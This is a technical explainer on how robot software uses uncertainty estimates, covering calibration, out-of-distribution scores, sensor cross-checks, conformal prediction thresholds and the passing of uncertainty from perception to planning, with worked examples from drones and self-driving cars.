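# Using uncertainty estimates from across a robot's software to prevent failures in its decisions

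## How a robot's software makes decisions and where uncertainty arises

A mobile robot, such as a delivery drone or a self-driving car, runs software that turns sensor data into movement many times a second. Any part of that software can be wrong. For example, an object detector may miss a power line, or a forecast may put a cyclist in the wrong lane. Many parts can also output an estimate of their uncertainty, such as a probability for a label or a margin of error around a position. Engineers want the rest of the software, or a person supervising it, to use those estimates to prevent failures. How well that works depends on where the errors come from and what the estimates mean, though the meaning of the estimates is less settled than the terminology suggests.

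### From camera image to propeller

Engineers usually build a robot's software as a chain of modules called the autonomy stack. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) lists the common modules for self-driving vehicles as perception, prediction, planning and control. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the same four for an imagined drone that delivers packages in a city, which makes a convenient running example.

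The drone's perception module takes in camera images and other sensor readings. It outputs the drone's position and velocity, and a list of nearby objects, each with a label and a location. The prediction module uses that list to forecast where each moving object may be over the next few seconds. The planning module combines the forecast with the destination and outputs a trajectory. The control module compares the trajectory with the drone's current state and sends commands to the propeller motors. Modules closer to the sensors are called upstream, and those closer to the motors are called downstream.

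Errors pass from module to module along with the data, so *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues) recommends that designers consider the ultimate effect of each component's errors. Suppose another drone crosses a drone's path, and perception gets its speed wrong by half a meter per second. Prediction extrapolates that speed, so its forecast of the other drone's position four seconds ahead is off by two meters. Planning leaves one and a half meters of clearance around the forecast position, and control follows the planned path accurately. The drones collide even though prediction, planning and control all worked as designed.

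Errors from separate sources also combine. *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI* (Senanayake, 2024) describes a vehicle that has to place a pedestrian on a map. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is slightly off, and tall buildings weaken the GPS signal, so the vehicle's own position is also uncertain. If the two errors are independent, their variances add. Standard deviations of 0.5 meters for the lidar and 1.2 meters for the vehicle's position give a combined standard deviation of √(0.25 + 1.44) = 1.3 meters, so a planner that receives only the lidar's figure underestimates the spread by more than half. Other road users add more uncertainty. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) considers two cars meeting at an intersection, where the other driver's intention is unknown,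 neither car's position is exact, and the forecast becomes less certain with every second ahead.

Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, put the chain into symbols. Module $i$ computes

$$(y_i, \sigma_i) = f_i(y_{i-1}, \sigma_{i-1}),$$

where $y_i$ is its ordinary output and $\sigma_i$ its uncertainty measure, which may be a single number, a distribution or a set, or empty if the module has none. The module's error $e_i$ is the gap between $y_i$ and the truth. During operation nobody has the truth, so $\sigma_i$ has to stand in for $e_i$. Two things then matter: how closely $\sigma_i$ follows $e_i$, and what the downstream modules do with it. Often they do nothing. According to Shah and colleagues, most self-driving vehicles operate without capturing the uncertainty, even where a module's output is highly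 uncertain.

Real stacks don't divide as neatly as the four boxes suggest. *The Unified Autonomy Stack* (Dharmadhikari, Khedekar et al., 2026) describes open-source software for drones and legged robots that plans on a map built during the mission. Because the map and the robot's estimated position on it may be wrong, further layers avoid obstacles by reacting to them directly. The last of these layers is a safety filter, which changes a command only when the command would take the robot outside a set of safe states. Waymo (2026) describes a robotaxi system that combines fast sensor fusion for immediate control with slower reasoning by vision-language models, which process images and text together.

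Other developers train one "end-to-end" network that maps sensor data directly to actions. A Waymo vice president told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on such systems introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026), though Waymo has a commercial interest in that view. A single network does have fewer interfaces from which to read an uncertainty estimate.

### Noise and ignorance

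Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two types. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) defines aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about which model produced the data. More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. In street scenes, Kendall and Gal found aleatoric uncertainty along object edges and on distant objects, and epistemic uncertainty on visually unusual pixels.

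The drone's uncertainty about a power line one pixel wide at dusk is mostly aleatoric, while its uncertainty about a type of construction crane that appears nowhere in the training images is epistemic. Training on pictures of the crane would help with the second problem, but more dusk photographs from the same camera would still show the power line one pixel wide. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so it is not strictly irreducible. A robot can often take such measurements by adding a sensor or moving closer.

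One way to estimate the split is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Let $p_k$ be the class probabilities from network $k$, $\bar p$ their average over $K$ networks, and $H$ the entropy, which for a yes-or-no question runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (even odds). Then

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} \;-\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k H[p_k]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;=\; \text{epistemic}.$$

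Two networks might each estimate the probability that an object is a wire. If both output 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one outputs 1 and the other 0, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic because it comes from the networks' disagreement. A planner that receives only the average cannot distinguish these cases.

The formula is less exact than it looks. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities, and that the epistemic term only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove. That estimate can be very poor. For example, if every network in the ensemble has the same blind spot and misses the crane, the networks agree and the term is near zero even though they are all wrong. The distinction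 is still useful for asking where an error came from, but measured values of either kind of uncertainty deserve some suspicion.

### Calibration

A model's confidence is of little use to a planner unless the model is calibrated, meaning that for every confidence level $c$, it is correct in a fraction $c$ of the cases to which it gives that confidence. Of the labels given confidence 0.7, for example, 70% should be correct. Similarly, a forecast region with a stated probability of 90% should contain the true future position 90% of the time.

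The usual summary of how far a classifier falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_m$ by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) works through an example with nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads, using five bins of width 0.2. The lowest two bins are empty.

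| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.51 (wrong), 0.58 | 0.545 | 0.50 | 0.045 × 2/9 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.63 (wrong), 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.6875 | 0.75 | 0.0625 × 4/9 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.92 (wrong) | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.2 × 3/9 |

The last column adds up to about 0.104. Nearly two thirds of that comes from the top bin, where the classifier is overconfident, which is more dangerous for a robot than being underconfident.

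ECE has known weaknesses. It depends on the number of bins, and using ten instead of five raises the figure for the same nine predictions to about 0.18. It can also be perfect for a useless model, such as one that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time on a collection that is 70% cats. Finally, it ignores the probabilities given to every label except the top one. Two detectors may both give 0.7 to "no creature", with one assigning the remaining 0.3 to "animal" and the other to "person". ECE treats these outputs the same, even though a car should respond to them differently.

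Calibration is also an average over a mix of cases, so a detector that is well calibrated on a test set can be overconfident in some of the conditions a robot meets. For example, a detector might always output 0.9 and be right 95% of the time by day and 70% of the time at night. On a test set that is four-fifths daylight, it is right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated on that set. On a night flight, it still outputs 0.9 but is right only 70% of the time.

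### Unfamiliar inputs and anomaly scores

If the training set had contained no night images, those inputs would be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data the model learned from. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the term has no agreed precise definition, and it covers several situations. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for a given input stays the same, as when a drone uses a detector at night that was trained on daytime images. In a label shift, the frequency of the answers changes, as when a pedestrian detector is used in a country with more pedestrians. In a concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes. For example, a learned model of the drone's motion becomes inaccurate as the motors wear out. In a semantic shift, an object belongs to no class the model has learned, so no label the model can output is correct.

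Software can compute an anomaly score, a number that rises as an input or a module's behavior looks less familiar. A common one uses the network's features $\phi(x)$, the numbers it computes just before its final answer. For each class $c$ the designers record the average $\mu_c$ of the training features, along with their covariance $\Sigma$. The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

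$$s(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c),$$

in which a departure counts for more in directions where the training features varied little. A simpler score is one minus the model's highest class probability. Either way, an alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold.

Because the distance is not a probability, a score of 40 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of known cases. Conformal prediction is one way to turn this comparison into a threshold with a chosen error rate. One minus the model's confidence is the probability of an error only while the model stays calibrated, which is difficult to ensure on shifted data.

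Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, think the problem is more fundamental. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate cats from dogs. If an airplane happens to share some of those features, it receives a confident label and a low score. An ambiguous picture of a cat may receive a high score even though it is ordinary for the training set. They see no simple fix, because training doesn't reward the classifier for telling airplanes from animals.

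How much this matters depends on what the monitor is for. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions, since a model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. By that standard, a warning about the ambiguous cat is reasonable. The airplane is still a problem because its label is wrong and neither score rises.

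*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three checks, using the example of a camera system that finds the runway during landing. The first tests whether the aircraft is within the conditions that the system's designers specified, such as weather or time of day. The second tests whether the image resembles the training data. The third tests whether this particular model is likely to be wrong on the image, which can be the case even when the image passes the first two checks.

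### Why the whole system matters

All of this concerns one model at a time. Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should instead reason about the competence of the whole robot. Their paper proposes a research agenda and reports no experiments, but its argument follows from facts about robots that are hard to dispute.

A robot must always act, even when it is uncertain. A program that sorts photographs can set a doubtful one aside, but for a drone in flight, even hovering and landing are actions. If the drone lands with impaired sensors, it may come down on a busy road. An alarm is therefore of little use by itself, so designers have to develop the monitor, the decision algorithm and the fallback behavior together.

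The same error also matters in one state and hardly at all in another. If the detector fails on an unfamiliar bird in the distance, probably nothing happens; if it fails on a nearby tree at high speed, the drone may have no room left to turn. Bickford Smith and colleagues supply a formula that fits the point. They measure the uncertainty of a belief $p$ about an unknown $z$ by the loss one should expect from the best available action $a$:

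$$h[p] = \min_a\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\,[\ell(a,z)].$$

Suppose a collision costs 100, a detour costs 5, and the probability of a wire across the direct route is 0.3. Flying straight on has an expected cost of 30, so the drone should take the detour, and $h$ is 5. If a second look could show for certain whether the wire is there, the drone would need the detour only 30% of the time, at an average cost of 1.5, so the look is worth up to 3.5. The look would be worth nothing if the possible wire were on a street the drone will never enter, even with the same probability of 0.3. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) applies similar reasoning to driving. It samples plausible versions of the scene, computes the cost of a plan in each, and estimates how far the cost would fall without the uncertainty.

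Deglurkar and colleagues go further, arguing that an uncertainty measure has meaning only through how the rest of the system uses it. That seems slightly too strong, because a calibrated probability keeps its meaning when engineers replace the planner, unlike a measure tuned to one planner's cost function. Still, nobody can judge from the perception module alone whether its estimates are good enough.

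Finally, the inputs within one trip are correlated. Developers train perception models on shuffled images from many trips in varied weather, but the weather usually stays the same during a single trip. Suppose a detector misses wires in 10% of images. If the failures were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be one in ten billion. But if haze causes all of them, the detector may miss wires in almost every image from a hazy flight. Statistical guarantees that assume independent samples can fail badly under these conditions.

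The robot's own behavior also changes its inputs. If the drone gathered its data while flying cautiously and then starts to fly aggressively, its learned models of how others react may no longer be accurate. The drone can reduce this risk by avoiding aggressive maneuvers where it has little data.

Sinha and colleagues sort the resulting problems into three timescales. In real time, the software must decide whether its current output is good enough to act on. Over a whole episode, such as one delivery, the robot runs in closed loop, meaning that its actions change what it senses next. The software must then tell sporadic errors from persistent ones and work out how many consecutive failures the robot can survive. Over the data lifecycle, which spans many deployments, engineers choose which recordings to keep, label and use for retraining. They need more than the recordings that precede crashes,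 because a reliable robot almost never crashes, even if its components err often. The main concern here is the first two timescales, which cover preventing failures while the robot is operating.

### What a robot can do about it

When the drone's software estimates a probability of 0.3 that the thin line ahead is a wire, its planner can widen the margin so that the path stays well clear of the line. It can also branch the plan, preparing one trajectory for a wire and another for open air. The two trajectories share the same first second or two, so the drone can take a closer look before the planner chooses between them. The planner can also limit the action by slowing down. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a racing car whose software scales down the requested speed when a classifier is unsure how sharp the coming bend is.

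To widen its margins or branch its plans, the planner needs a probability or a region it can compute with. The other responses may need only a score and a threshold. An alarm can switch the drone to a simpler fallback behavior, such as hovering or landing, if the drone can still do so without the failed component. Or the drone can ask a person to check the image, but it needs somewhere safe to wait for the answer.

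## Turning a model's scores into warnings with known error rates

Many parts of a robot's software can produce a score to trigger an alarm, but the error rate of an alarm based on a raw score is rarely known. Engineers therefore use recorded data to set the alarm's threshold, and the resulting error rate holds only while new data resemble the recordings.

### Scores from a single model

The cheapest score is the classifier's own confidence. The network's last layer computes a number $z_c$ for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1:

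$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The confidence is the largest $p_c$. It depends only on the differences between the $z_c$, and the formula doesn't measure whether an input is unfamiliar. If the values for "bird" and "wire" are 2 and 0, the confidence in "bird" is 0.88. If an unfamiliar image happens to triple both values, to 6 and 0, the confidence rises to 0.998. As Sinha and colleagues note, softmax outputs are often confidently wrong on out-of-distribution data.

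Disagreement within an ensemble can expose some of these errors. For a continuous output, such as the robot's next state, the score is the variance of the $M$ networks' predictions $\hat s^{(m)}$ around their average $\bar s$:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl\lVert \hat s^{(m)}-\bar s\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that needs less computation, runs one network several times with random units switched off and measures the spread of the outputs. Both methods miss an error that all the networks or runs share. Combining the outputs can also introduce errors. In *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), six networks each drew 3D boxes around the objects in a street scene. The software that matched boxes belonging to the same object often merged neighboring traffic cones and barriers. With a camera-based detector, the ensemble had a slightly higher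 calibration error than a single uncorrected network (9.1% against 8.6%) and detected objects less accurately.

Distance in feature space, such as the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, works well when inputs differ greatly from the training data. In *SEVI* (2026), a robot plugged in a USB connector, and the distance averaged about 1.2 in ordinary runs but exceeded 8.5 once the researchers added unfamiliar objects and changed the cable. The distance often fails on inputs that are close in meaning to the training data, according to *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It also assumes that the familiar features form a roughly elliptical cloud. A density estimate does not make that assumption and gives a high score to any input in a sparsely populated region, but it needs far more data as the number of features grows.

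Another score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input $x$ into a short code $f(x)$ and rebuilds the input from it as $g(f(x))$. Engineers train the autoencoder only on normal data and use $\lVert x-g(f(x))\rVert^2$ as the score, expecting it to be high for abnormal inputs because the network should rebuild them poorly. However, a powerful enough autoencoder can rebuild abnormal inputs well too. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) reports this problem with Cosmos, a video model originally trained for reconstruction. Cosmos rebuilt even videos of failures with so little error that reconstruction error was among the worst scores tested. The Mahalanobis distance detected every out-of-distribution run in the main comparison, though it was prone to overfitting the data used to set its threshold.

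### Disagreement between sensors and modules

A robot with several sensors can also compare their outputs. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, did this for Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software, in a driving simulator. Apollo detects obstacles separately by lidar, camera and radar, then fuses the three lists into one. That makes four lists and six pairs of lists. For each pair, the monitor runs three tests within the area that both sensors cover:

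- whether the two lists contain the same number of obstacles;
- whether matched obstacles lie within 2.5 meters of each other;
- whether matched obstacles have the same label.

A failed test shows that at least one list is probably wrong, but not which one, so the monitor uses a diagnostic graph that links every test to the faults that could make it fail. If the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, but the lidar and radar agree, a single camera fault explains all three results. For the camera to be right, the lidar and radar would both have to be wrong in the same way.

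The probabilistic version weighs such explanations. Let $f_i$ be 1 if fault $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ the probability that the test catches the fault, and $a_i$ the probability of a false alarm. Then

$$\Pr(\text{pass}\mid f)=\prod_i (1-d_i)^{f_i}(1-a_i)^{1-f_i}.$$

With $d_i=0.9$ and $a_i=0.02$ for both camera and lidar, a test passes with probability 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 if only the camera is at fault, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if both are. A lower probability for two faults is reasonable if the faults are unrelated. But when both detectors miss the same object, their lists agree and the test passes, so the probability should be higher than for a single fault.

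In one of the simulations, a deer crossed the road, and the radar detected it but the camera did not. The monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view, the camera and lidar missed it, and the alarm stopped for a few meters of driving. In ten more runs at different times of day and in different weather, the first alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms.

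Across the main set of scenarios, the probabilistic method classified 93% of the possible faults correctly, compared with 85% for a simple rule that marks every module involved in a failed test as faulty. The simple rule was better at detecting whether anything was wrong (89% against 77%), because the probabilistic method sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. An engineer who has to find the faulty module needs the probabilistic method, but a robot that will stop for any serious fault may not need it.

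Checks can also compare a module with its own input. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) gives the example of a lidar scan in which many points coincide. This reveals a lidar fault before the next module uses the scan. All such checks need redundancy, and a robot with one camera and one end-to-end network has little.

### Split conformal prediction

Turning any score into a warning requires a threshold. Split conformal prediction sets the threshold using a short argument about ranks. Gibbs and Candès (2021) present this argument in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* before extending it.

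A robot might have a module that forecasts where a cyclist will be in two seconds. Engineers set aside $n$ recorded forecasts that they did not use for training. For each one, they compute a score $s_i$, here the distance between the forecast and the cyclist's true position. They then sort the scores so that $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$th smallest. When the robot makes a new forecast, its error $s_{n+1}$ is still unknown.

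The argument assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ cases is equally likely. Leaving ties aside, the new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It is among the $k$ smallest with probability $k/(n+1)$, and that happens exactly when it is no larger than $s_{(k)}$. So

$$\Pr\bigl(s_{n+1}\le s_{(k)}\bigr)=\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

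To keep the error rate at or below $\alpha$, the engineers choose $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and a 5% error rate, $k$ = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 1.8 meters, a circle of radius 1.8 meters around the next forecast will contain the cyclist with probability 95/100, and a planner can use the circle as a margin.

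The derivation doesn't depend on any property of the forecasting model, so a poor model gets the same guarantee as a good one, but with a larger circle. With fewer than 19 scores, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the only region that guarantees 95% is the whole map.

The choice of recordings determines whether an alarm's threshold controls the rate of false alarms or the rate of missed dangers. If the 99 scores are anomaly scores from ordinary flights, an alarm that sounds above the 95th smallest score will give a false alarm on 5% of ordinary flights. If the scores come from flights that were about to go wrong, engineers would set the threshold at the fifth smallest, and the alarm would miss 5% of dangerous cases. Engineers can calibrate the trigger for a fallback in either way.

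*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) controls missed detections, since an unnecessary warning is usually only a nuisance. Its driver-warning system forecasts the positions of nearby cars and compares the predicted separations with those from recorded dangerous situations. About 30 dangerous examples are enough to limit the miss rate to 5%. In tests on recorded driving, the miss rate stayed within the bound, and for many settings fewer than 1% of safe situations set off a warning.

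Luo and colleagues contrast this with standard statistical learning bounds, for which the number of examples grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the miss rate. The formula for those bounds gives about 600 examples for a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence. The practical gap can be smaller. If a threshold fixed in advance catches all of 59 independent dangerous examples, that supports the same claim, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Dangerous examples are hard to collect, though, so halving the number is still useful.

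No threshold can make up for a score that doesn't distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones. If both produce the same distribution of scores, a warning system that misses only 5% of the dangerous situations will also warn in about 95% of the safe ones.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Like calibration, the 95% is an average over a mix of situations. Suppose 90% of the recorded cyclists were riding straight ahead and 10% were turning. If the circle contains 99% of the first group and only 59% of the second, the overall figure is still 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 95%. But the turning cyclists are the most likely to cross the robot's path. Engineers can calibrate a separate threshold for turning cyclists if they can recognize them in time and have enough recordings of them.

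The 95% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. A company has only one set, which may contain unusually easy cases. With 99 calibration scores, the threshold's true coverage varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

Inputs within one trip are correlated, which makes exchangeability hard to achieve. Ten thousand frames from ten flights, for example, are not ten thousand separate cases. Luo and colleagues take calibration examples from different driving scenes. A new moment from another scene is then exchangeable with them, even though successive moments within that scene are not independent. The guarantee therefore applies to each moment individually, and several warnings may still fail together. Such joint failures matter little to a driver who faces one dangerous situation in a lifetime, but much more to the operator of a large fleet.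 Luo and colleagues found no strong correlation between failures in two driving datasets, but recorded data cannot rule out a common cause that has not yet occurred. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) avoids part of the problem by using only the first unsafe state of each run, which yields an error rate for whole runs.

A change in the robot's own behavior also breaks the assumption. If engineers calibrate the 1.8-meter circle during cautious driving and then install a planner that uses it to pass cyclists more closely, the cyclists may swerve or brake, and the 95% guarantee no longer holds. Recalibrating on recordings made with the new planner would restore the guarantee until the planner changes again.

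### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Gibbs and Candès deal with changing conditions by updating the threshold after every prediction. Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate that the software uses to pick the threshold at step $t$. Let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if the truth fell outside the predicted region and 0 if it fell inside. Then

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

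where $\gamma$ is the step size. With a 5% target and $\gamma$ = 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.00475 and so enlarges the next region. Each success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.00025 and shrinks the region slightly. Nineteen successes cancel one miss, so the error rate settles at one in twenty.

The method needs no assumption about how the data arise. Let $m_T$ be the share of the first $T$ predictions that missed. If $\alpha_1$ is at most one half, the bound that Gibbs and Candès prove comes to

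$$|m_T-\alpha|\;\le\;\frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac{1-\alpha_1}{\gamma}\right).$$

With $\alpha_1$ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 191/$T$. The bound guarantees nothing for the first 191 steps, and it takes 19,100 steps to guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the target. At ten predictions a second, that takes 32 minutes, which is longer than many delivery flights.

Even over a long run, the errors may fall at the worst moments. A robot with a 5% average error rate could miss every cyclist at one difficult intersection if it made few errors during hours of easy road. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over a stream of data as a weaker guarantee than the usual one.

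The guarantee also depends on regions that a planner may be unable to use. Eleven misses in a row would push $\alpha_t$ from 0.05 to below zero, and the region would then cover the whole map. A region that large cannot miss, which is how the proof limits the number of errors, but it leaves the robot nowhere to go. A larger $\gamma$ makes the region adjust faster but also makes it swing between too small and too large.

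Finally, the update requires the true answer. A robot can check a two-second forecast of a cyclist's movement two seconds later if it can still see the cyclist, but it usually cannot check whether a patch of sky it labeled "empty" contained a wire. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock-market volatility, where the true value becomes available every day.

### Rare faults and frequent frames

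A low false-alarm rate per frame can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a fault affects 1 frame in 10,000 and that a monitor detects 99% of faults, with false alarms on 1% of normal frames. Among a million frames, 100 are faulty, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{99}{99+9{,}999}\approx 1\%.$$

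At ten frames a second, the robot processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the same monitor raises about 360 false alarms an hour. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 still leaves 3.6 false alarms an hour, and only about half of all alarms would be real. Alarms tend to come in bursts, so a person would notice fewer separate events than these figures suggest. Even so, a robot that lands at every alarm would complete few deliveries.

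At 10 frames per second, one false alarm per thousand hours would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 36 million frames. Conformal prediction needs about 36 million exchangeable calibration scores to certify a useful threshold at that rate.

Waiting for several alarms in a row helps less than it would if false alarms were independent. A low sun or a dirty lens can cause false alarms on hundreds of consecutive frames, and each frame of waiting leaves less time to brake.

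Published tests often obscure the problem because they report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, regardless of how rare faults are. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander and also measured false alarms and delays. When an engine command got stuck, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.92, but a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal time steps also flagged 51% of the normal ones.

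A strict threshold avoids this but delays the alarm. The detector with the best average AUROC (0.87) compares the lander's movement with an ensemble's predictions. When Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in held-out normal data, it took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, with missed alarms counted as 334 steps, the maximum. A detector using simple statistics of recent measurements took an average of 49 steps.

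### How the scores hold up in new conditions

In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured several scores on a small physical self-driving car on an indoor track about 20 meters long. A network predicts from a camera image whether the car will stay safely close to its path. The researchers trained it on normal driving, then tested it with dark images, blurred images, disturbed steering and throttle commands, and processing delays. The table gives the AUROC for telling each condition from normal driving.

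| Score | Dark | Blur | Disturbed commands | Delay | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Entropy of the output | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Size of the feature vector | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

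The network's own confidence was almost useless for this purpose. Reconstruction error worked best, although it did poorly with Cosmos, and this is probably because the autoencoder here had learned only one track and reconstructed anything else badly. Reconstruction error even detected faulty commands. These leave individual images looking normal, but they made the car drift, and the camera then recorded unfamiliar views. Such an alarm comes only after the car has begun to go off course.

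In the same experiment, the expected calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, averaged 0.27 over the four conditions. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that softens all confidences by a single factor fitted on normal data, reduced it to 0.22. Mao and colleagues averaged predictions over slightly altered copies of each image and made the softening factor grow with the anomaly scores. This cut the error to 0.12, about the same as their method's error in normal driving. They had fitted the correction with artificial disturbances of other types, so it worked in conditions it had not been fitted to, though they showed this on only one car and one track.

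Beemelmanns and colleagues found a similar pattern in street scenes. After a standard correction for each object class, their camera-based detector had a calibration error of 3.0% on ordinary images and 7.4% on artificially corrupted ones, such as images with added snow. When the correction also took into account how familiar each detected object's features were, the error on corrupted images fell only to 7.2%. This change helped more when they fitted everything on drives in Boston and tested in Singapore, lowering the error from 5.1% to 3.6%. Results on artificial corruptions are thus an uncertain guide to real changes of place or weather, a concern that *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) raises for image classifiers.

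*ReVar3R* (2026), which concerns 3D reconstruction from images, reports that corrections fitted on one dataset calibrated poorly on another, both for its own method and for a competitor. Which score ranks errors better can also change with the sample. On one dataset, the paper's method ranked errors better than the model's built-in confidence in a sample of ten sets of images from four scenes, but worse in a sample of 24 sets from nine scenes.

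## Carrying uncertainty from perception and prediction to the planner

A planner can act on uncertainty only if upstream modules pass on their uncertainty estimates, which they often don't. According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), the interfaces between modules often carry only a few descriptors, such as an object's position, velocity and acceleration. A module may compute a full probability distribution, but the next module receives a single value and treats it as exact. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, blame this practice in part for two deaths, including one in the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona.

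### What a narrow interface discards

Suppose a detector gives an object a probability of 0.48 of being a bicycle and 0.45 of being a pedestrian. If it passes on only the label "bicycle", the predictor forecasts movement along the lane at cycling speed and ignores the chance that the object is a pedestrian who might step sideways. If the two probabilities swap in the next image, this small change in the detector's estimate completely changes the forecast, and the planner may swerve or brake in response.

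*Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports many such switches in a dataset of recorded driving from Lyft. The most probable class changed for 2.1% of road users during observation. Most switches were to or from "unknown", but 14,500 road users changed from one known class to another. A majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of the switches, so most were not momentary.

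A tracker, which links detections of the same object over time, also loses information if it passes on only its best estimate of the position. The loss is greatest when several detections could belong to the object. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, give each candidate detection $k$ a weight $w_k$, a position $\mu_k$ and a covariance $\Sigma_k$. With $\bar\mu$ as the weighted average position, the total covariance is

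$$\Sigma=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\Sigma_k}_{\text{error in each position}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^{\top}}_{\text{doubt about which detection}}.$$

Suppose two pedestrians pass each other, and the tracker finds two equally good detections 2 meters apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 meters. The average position is midway between the detections, where nobody is walking. Along the line between them, the variance is 0.3² + 1² = 1.09, so the standard deviation is 1.04 meters. If the predictor receives the average position without the covariance, it starts from that point and treats it as exact.

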